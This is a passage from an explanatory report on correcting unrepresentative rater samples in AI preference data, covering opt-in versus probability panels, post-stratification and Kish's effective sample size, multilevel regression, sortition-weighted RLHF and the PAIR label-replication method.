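| Random order, recorded for each person | Question-order and position effects on averages | More scatter between people, and no active learning |
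| Repeated items | Unstable answers, which it measures but does not correct | A few per cent more ratings |

Probability samples have the best record. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* describes a 2021 test of six samples of about 5,000 US adults each. Three came from panels that recruit people at random from postal addresses. The other three came from opt-in suppliers, which filled the same quotas for age by gender, race and ethnicity, and education. Pew weighted all six the same way and compared them with 28 benchmarks, mostly from government surveys. The average error was 2.6 percentage points for the random panels and 5.8 for the opt-in samples, so quotas and weighting did not make the opt-in samples as accurate as the random panels.

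Random recruitment doesn't eliminate self-selection, because people can refuse to join. All three random panels overestimated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, while the opt-in samples were within 3 points. Random recruitment is also expensive, and Pew Research Center (2023) notes that the cost can be particularly high when recruiting enough members of a small group. Goel, Obeng and Rothschild, in *Non-Representative Surveys*, defend opt-in polls as fast, cheap and mostly accurate. A developer who can't afford a large random sample could ask a small one a few of the same questions to estimate how far off the opt-in answers are.

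Quotas depend on what people say about themselves. In Pew's opt-in samples, 19 per cent of people who said they were Hispanic answered yes to at least 10 of 16 yes-or-no questions, compared with 8 per cent of all respondents and 1 or 2 per cent on the random panels. Pew attributes much of the opt-in error to such "bogus respondents". Some of them may not have been Hispanic, so a supplier that struggles to fill a quota may be filling it with false answers.

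Researchers can stagger a study by releasing places in small batches. In *Is Online Data Collection Affected by Time of Day Bias?*, Roggina and Moss also suggest launching separately in each time zone and preventing people from taking part twice. They write for CloudResearch, which sells tools for this. Staggering balances the times of day at which people take part, but it doesn't reach those who rarely log in. Inviting members at random and keeping each invitation open for ten days would reach more of them. In the earlier example of a panel with 1,000 daily users and 4,000 who log in one day in ten, about 65 per cent of the occasional users would see their invitation. Daily users would then make up 28 per cent of the sample instead of 71 per cent, compared with 20 per cent of the panel.

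Eckman and colleagues point out that randomising the order of items stops any single order from affecting everyone in the same way, though it doesn't eliminate order effects. They also recommend testing instructions on a small group first and logging how long people spend on each screen and which device they use. In surveys, people who answered too fast slowed down when told to, and being told didn't make them quit.

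Even a few repeated items can show roughly how consistent a rater is. In *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree* (2026), one person rated 160 AI outputs, eight of which appeared a second time under a different label. The repeat scores matched the originals exactly 54.2 per cent of the time and came within one point 86.1 per cent of the time. Eight items are too few to give a precise rate, but these results are a reason not to read much into a one-point difference. It is safer to use repeats to measure consistency than to filter out raters, because dropping inconsistent raters can also remove a point of view if the people who hold it are less consistent.

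### Weighting two groups

If the answers are already in, the usual remedy is post-stratification. The developer who asked about medical answers had 750 respondents from group A and 250 from group B, although each group is half of the population. Each person's weight is the group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. That gives 0.5/0.75, or 2/3, for members of A and 0.5/0.25, or 2, for members of B. With 60 per cent support in A and 30 per cent in B, the weighted result is

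$$\frac{750 \times \tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.60 \;+\; 250 \times 2 \times 0.30}{750 \times \tfrac{2}{3} \;+\; 250 \times 2} = 0.45$$

which is the true figure. The sample alone could never have produced it, because the population shares have to come from somewhere else. *Pseudo Empirical Likelihood Inference for Non-Probability Survey Samples* (2025) makes the same point about opt-in samples in general.

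Weighting makes the result less precise, because half of it now depends on only 250 people. The statistician Leslie Kish's formula estimates the loss:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1{,}000^2}{750 \times \tfrac{4}{9} + 250 \times 4} = 750$$

The 1,000 respondents give the same precision as 750 equally weighted ones, a design effect of 1.33 (1,000/750). The same formula gives the effective number of raters in a preference dataset. If the developer had used a quota to recruit 500 people from each group, every weight would be 1 and the effective sample size would be 1,000.

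Kish's formula measures variance but not the bias that remains after weighting. Suppose that the members of B who take part favour the direct answer at 40 per cent, while B as a whole favours it at 30. The weighted result is then 50 per cent, which is closer to the true figure of 45 than the unweighted 55. The survey is only about as accurate as a random sample of 100 people, but Kish's formula still gives an effective sample size of 750. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) instead uses a "bias-aware" effective sample size, which can be calculated in its simulations because the population's true answers are known.

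Such differences within a group arise when something unmeasured affects both whether people take part and how they answer. *Countering Non-Ignorable Nonresponse in Survey Models with Randomized Response Instruments* gives the example of social trust. If trusting people are more likely to answer surveys and also more likely to disapprove of Donald Trump, a conventionally weighted sample will understate his support.

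Researchers can look for this by randomly varying how hard they try to recruit people. For example, 20 per cent of invited members of B might take part for the standard fee, with 40 per cent of those participants favouring the direct answer. At double the fee, 40 per cent might take part, with 35 per cent of them favouring it. Only 30 per cent of the extra participants would then favour the direct answer, so the standard sample overstates support for it. This reasoning assumes that the fee itself doesn't change anyone's answer, and it can't establish the views of the 60 per cent who still refuse.

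Weights are less necessary in a split-ballot experiment, which compares two randomly assigned versions of a survey. *Worth Weighting?* found that in experiments on samples from leading online survey firms, weighted and unweighted effects did not appear to differ substantially, but weighting greatly reduced the chance of detecting an effect. A developer could test for an order effect without weights and still use them to estimate the level of support.

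### Groups with very few respondents

Plain post-stratification fails when groups are small. Crossing age, sex, education and ethnicity in the earlier example produced 160 combinations with about six people in each, and a combination with no respondents has nobody to weight. Multilevel regression with post-stratification (MRP) fills these gaps by borrowing information from similar people. In a simplified form, it estimates the answer of each combination *g* as

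$$\hat{y}_g = \lambda_g\,\bar{y}_g + (1-\lambda_g)\,\mu_g, \qquad \lambda_g = \frac{n_g}{n_g + \sigma^2/\tau^2}$$

Here *ȳ* is the average answer of the *n* respondents in the combination, and *μ* is what a regression on the whole sample predicts for people with those traits. The variance of answers within a combination is *σ*², and *τ*² measures how far combinations typically differ from the prediction.

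In a combination with four respondents, three might say yes where the regression predicts 40 per cent. If *σ*² is 0.24 and combinations typically differ from the prediction by 10 points, *λ* is 1/7 and the estimate is 45 per cent, only 5 points above the prediction. If there were 240 respondents and the same 75 per cent said yes, the estimate would be 72 per cent. The second step is ordinary post-stratification, which averages all the estimates, weighting each by its combination's share of the population.

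MRP needs a separate model for every question, which is laborious for a long values survey. It also needs population counts for every combination of traits, and *On the Use of Auxiliary Variables in Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (2025) examines how heavily the method depends on such information. Modelling cannot correct the example in which B's participants differ from the rest of B. MRP would also return about 50 per cent in that case, because the data do not show how the absent members would have answered.

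### How much does weighting repair?

Tests against known figures suggest that weighting removes some of the error in opt-in samples but rarely most of it. In *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*, Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018) repeatedly drew samples of 2,000 to 8,000 from more than 30,000 interviews from three opt-in suppliers. Their simplest method was raking, which adjusts the weights to match the population on one trait at a time, repeating until all the traits match. They also tried two more elaborate methods and various combinations, but not MRP. The average bias across 24 benchmarks was 8.4 points before weighting, and no procedure reduced it below 6.

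The choice of weighting traits mattered more than the weighting method. Adding party, ideology, voter registration and evangelical identity to the basic demographics removed another 1.4 points of bias, while no complex method improved on raking by more than 0.3 points. The added traits helped most on questions related to them. On political engagement, demographic weighting reduced an average bias of 22.3 points by only 2.9, while weighting on both sets of traits reduced it by 11.7. On personal finances, adding the political traits made the estimates slightly worse.

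The choice of raking variables can also change which side appears to have a majority. Raking on demographics alone put support for the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law, at 51 per cent, while including the political traits reduced it to 46 per cent. Increasing the sample from 2,000 to 8,000 interviews cut the average margin of error from 1.8 to 0.5 points but left the average bias of the fully raked estimates at 6.3 points.

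Pollard, Robbins and Griswold (2026) report a much better result in *A Demonstration of Propensity-Score Weighting to Adjust a Social Media Nonprobability Sample*. They compared 822 Twitter users with 1,972 people from a probability sample. The Twitter users were younger, better educated and more liberal. The researchers used demographics, ideology, and psychological and technology-related traits to estimate each person's chance of belonging to one sample or the other, then weighted the Twitter users accordingly. After weighting, the two samples agreed on 25 of 27 attitudes.

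Low precision may explain part of that agreement. If the weights halved the effective size of the Twitter sample, a gap of less than about 5 points on an evenly split question would not be statistically significant. The researchers also compared their results with another survey rather than with known figures. Still, ideology is closely related to the political attitudes the study measured, so the results support Mercer and colleagues' conclusion that well-chosen traits matter.

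*Comparing the Accuracy of Univariate, Bivariate, and Multivariate Estimates* (2025) examined eight German surveys and found that adjustment only "somewhat improved" the accuracy of the opt-in surveys. Correlations between answers were more accurate than percentages. The review *Making Online Polls More Accurate* (2025) concludes that weighting can reduce bias in some cases but cannot eliminate it.

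*Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (2024) notes that weighting also assumes that people answer accurately. If people who say yes to everything are equally common in every group, reweighting the groups cannot remove the false support they add.

### Training on a panel drawn by lottery

Two recent methods apply these ideas to training data. The first uses sortition, the selection of citizens' assemblies by lottery. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, applied it to the PRISM raters, with the US adult population as the target. They set quotas for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. The LEXIMIN algorithm then constructed a lottery over panels that met all the quotas. It makes the lowest selection probability of any rater as high as possible, then the second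 lowest, and so on. Raters with the same recorded traits get the same probability.

In the Hard Panel scheme, the researchers draw one panel and train only on its members' choices. In the Soft Panel scheme, they keep everyone and weight each rater by the probability of selection. If *L* is a model's average error on rater *i*'s comparisons, *S* is a panel of *k* raters, and *π* is the probability of selection, training minimises

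$$\text{Hard: } \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in S} L_i \qquad\qquad \text{Soft: } \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i} \pi_i L_i$$

The first expression, averaged over all the panels the lottery might draw, equals the second, because each rater appears in a fraction *π* of the panels. In the two-group example, a balanced panel of 100 would select each member of A with probability 50/750 and each member of B with probability 50/250. These probabilities have a ratio of one to three, as do the weights of 2/3 and 2. With a single trait, the Soft Panel is therefore post-stratification applied to training. Both schemes also divide by each rater's number of comparisons, which stops the busiest raters from dominating.

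Sana and colleagues trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B on different parts of PRISM. They tested the models using the 75 principles from Huang and colleagues' public consultation. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions about each principle and ranked the models' answers to each question five times, with the answers in random order. Each model's score below is the average number of its four rivals that it beat.

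| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's own representative US sample | 230 | 9,541 | 2.12 |
| Soft Panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2.01 |
| All raters, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | None | None | 1.49 |

The Hard Panel model beat the model trained on all raters in 61.8 per cent of rankings, and the Soft Panel model beat it in 52.0 per cent. The order was the same for models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, and the Soft Panel's advantage grew with model size.

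These results are weaker evidence for representativeness than they seem. Both schemes aim at the same balance of raters, so balance alone can't explain why one gained so much more than the other. Among the four trained models, scores rose as the datasets got smaller. All four received the same number of training updates, so the Hard Panel model was trained on each comparison about 20 times and the model using all raters was trained on each one twice. Sana and colleagues retrained the Hard Panel and US-sample models with fewer updates, and the order held with slightly smaller gaps, but the Hard Panel model was still trained on each comparison about 12 times. A model trained on a panel of 145 raters chosen at random without quotas would be a better control, but the main comparison of five models did not include one.

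The comparison between the Soft Panel and all raters is cleaner because both used the same data, but some of the 2-point advantage may come from counting each rater equally rather than from demographic balance.

The panel also matched American demographics, but only 56 of its 145 members were in PRISM's US study, and 27 were in the UK study. The same AI model wrote the questions and judged the answers, with no human check. The principles came from a consultation that excluded people who didn't follow AI news.

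A later version for the machine learning conference ICML 2026, *Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, adds a second dataset and tests of panel size and weighting. It concludes more cautiously that the correction is "useful but dataset-dependent". The Hard Panel did best on PRISM, but the Soft Panel was more competitive when a hard selection would have discarded much higher-quality data.

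Both schemes change who counts in training but not how their choices are combined, so a majority can still win every contested comparison. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with a method that reflects opinions in proportion to their share of the population.

### Copying the labels of missing groups

The second method, Population-Aligned Instance Replication (PAIR), makes extra copies of labels from under-represented raters. In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) calculate ordinary post-stratification weights, multiply them all by a constant and round them to whole numbers. A label with a rounded weight of 2 appears twice in the training data. Rounding can lose small corrections, since a weight of 1.4 becomes 1, but a larger constant reduces the problem.

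The test of PAIR used 3,000 tweets that many people had labelled for offensive language and hate speech. The real labels were used to simulate a population split equally between lenient and strict raters. Lenient raters were 5 to 30 percentage points less likely than the original labellers to flag a tweet, and strict raters were more likely by the same amount. The representative dataset had six labels per tweet from each type of rater. The first skewed dataset had six lenient labels and three strict ones per tweet, and another had nine lenient and three strict. PAIR started from the first skewed dataset and copied each strict label once.

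The researchers trained a small language model, RoBERTa, on each dataset and measured the average gap between its predicted probability for a tweet and the share of labellers who had flagged it. For offensive language, when the data were skewed, the gap grew as the two types of rater differed more. After PAIR's correction, the gap stayed about as small as with representative data. A standard accuracy measure barely differed between the datasets, so a developer who checked only whether the model's yes-or-no answers were right would have missed both the bias and the repair.

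PAIR did not help with hate speech, which was much rarer. The researchers attribute this to the rarity and the design of the simulation, and a small calculation supports their explanation. If 5 per cent of labellers flagged a tweet, shifting the two types 20 points in opposite directions gives 0 and 25 per cent, because a probability can't fall below zero. The average is then 12.5 per cent instead of 5, so the "representative" data overstate how often people flag the tweet. This can't happen with tweets that 40 to 60 per cent of labellers had flagged, and on those there were signs that PAIR also helped with hate speech.

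The simulation tested PAIR under favourable conditions. There were only two types of rater, the researchers knew each rater's type, and nothing else about the raters affected their labels. With real raters, a developer would have to find out which traits matter, obtain population figures for them and trust raters to report their own traits truthfully. Copying labels also adds no new opinions. If six labels appear once and three appear twice, the dataset contains twelve labels, but its effective sample size by Kish's formula is eight.

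### Do balanced demographics produce balanced values?

Critics of quotas and demographic weights object that people of the same age, sex and education can hold very different values. Sorensen and colleagues found value clusters that cut across demographic groups, and Sana and colleagues concede that quotas are "imperfect proxies for values". A panel could match the census on seven traits and still overrepresent people who enjoy talking to chatbots.

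One reply is to balance samples on other traits as well as demographics. YouGov, a polling company that does this, argued in response to an earlier Pew test that there is "nothing sacrosanct about demographics", which are just convenient to weight by. YouGov has a commercial interest in the argument, but an independent analysis by the Advertising Research Foundation (ARF) also favours adding traits. It covered more than 100 questions and 17 sources of respondents. Adding traits such as time spent online, education and political party reduced bias by 23 per cent beyond what age, gender and race achieved. Adding attitudes, such as how hopeful people felt, raised the reduction to 35 per cent.

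The reply works well in the medical example if the developer can find the right trait. Suppose that one-third of B's members use AI every day, and that 50 per cent of these daily users and 20 per cent of the others favour the direct answer. B's overall support is then 30 per cent. If two-thirds of the B members who take part are daily users, support among participants from B is 40 per cent. Weighting B on AI use as well restores the correct total of 45 per cent, but it reduces Kish's effective sample size from 750 to about 545, because the 83 participants from B who don't use AI every day each need a weight of 4.

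For this correction, the developer needs to know how many members of B use AI every day. A census won't contain that figure, and data on how many people value independence over obedience are even harder to find. The developer could get a benchmark from a probability survey that asked about those values, but any error in that survey would carry over into the correction. Measuring more traits can therefore narrow the gap between demographic balance and balance of values, but it can't show that the gap has closed.

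### What a dataset's documentation must record

An outsider can apply or check these corrections only if the dataset contains the necessary details.

| What might an outsider check? | What does the dataset need to record? |
|---|---|
| Who could have taken part? | Target population, recruitment route, eligibility rules, quotas and pay |
| Who dropped out or was removed? | Numbers at each stage, with the reason for each removal |
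| Are the weights right? | Each rater's traits, the weights and the source of the population figures |
| Does anyone dominate? | A code linking all of a rater's judgements |
| Did the time matter? | Start and finish of each judgement, the rater's time zone and serial position |
| Did the order matter? | Everything each person saw, in sequence, including which response came first |
| Are the answers stable? | Which items were repeats, and both answers |
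| Did editing change the result? | The original answers and the rules for cleaning or merging them |

A demographic summary can reveal a skew among raters, but it is not enough to correct it. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI gave its labellers an optional, anonymous survey, which showed that they were more likely to be White and American. Because the survey was anonymous, nobody could use it to weight the judgements or compare different groups' preferences. Sana and colleagues could reweight PRISM because its rater codes link each person's traits to their choices.

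The recorded answers should also preserve raters' uncertainty. Taubenfeld and colleagues let raters choose "neutral" or mark a scenario as faulty, and counted a neutral answer as half a vote for each action. With this scoring, a scenario that left every rater undecided and one that split raters firmly and evenly would both show 50 per cent support, and only the individual answers would distinguish them.

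Full records make people easier to identify. Someone's age, religion, job status and country may be enough to single them out in a dataset of 1,500 people, and exact working times add more clues. Eckman and colleagues warn in the PAIR paper that even weights derived from personal traits may raise confidentiality concerns, since an unusually large weight marks a member of a rare group. A developer can instead publish broad categories and the order of events without clock times, and let vetted researchers analyse the full record under a confidentiality agreement.
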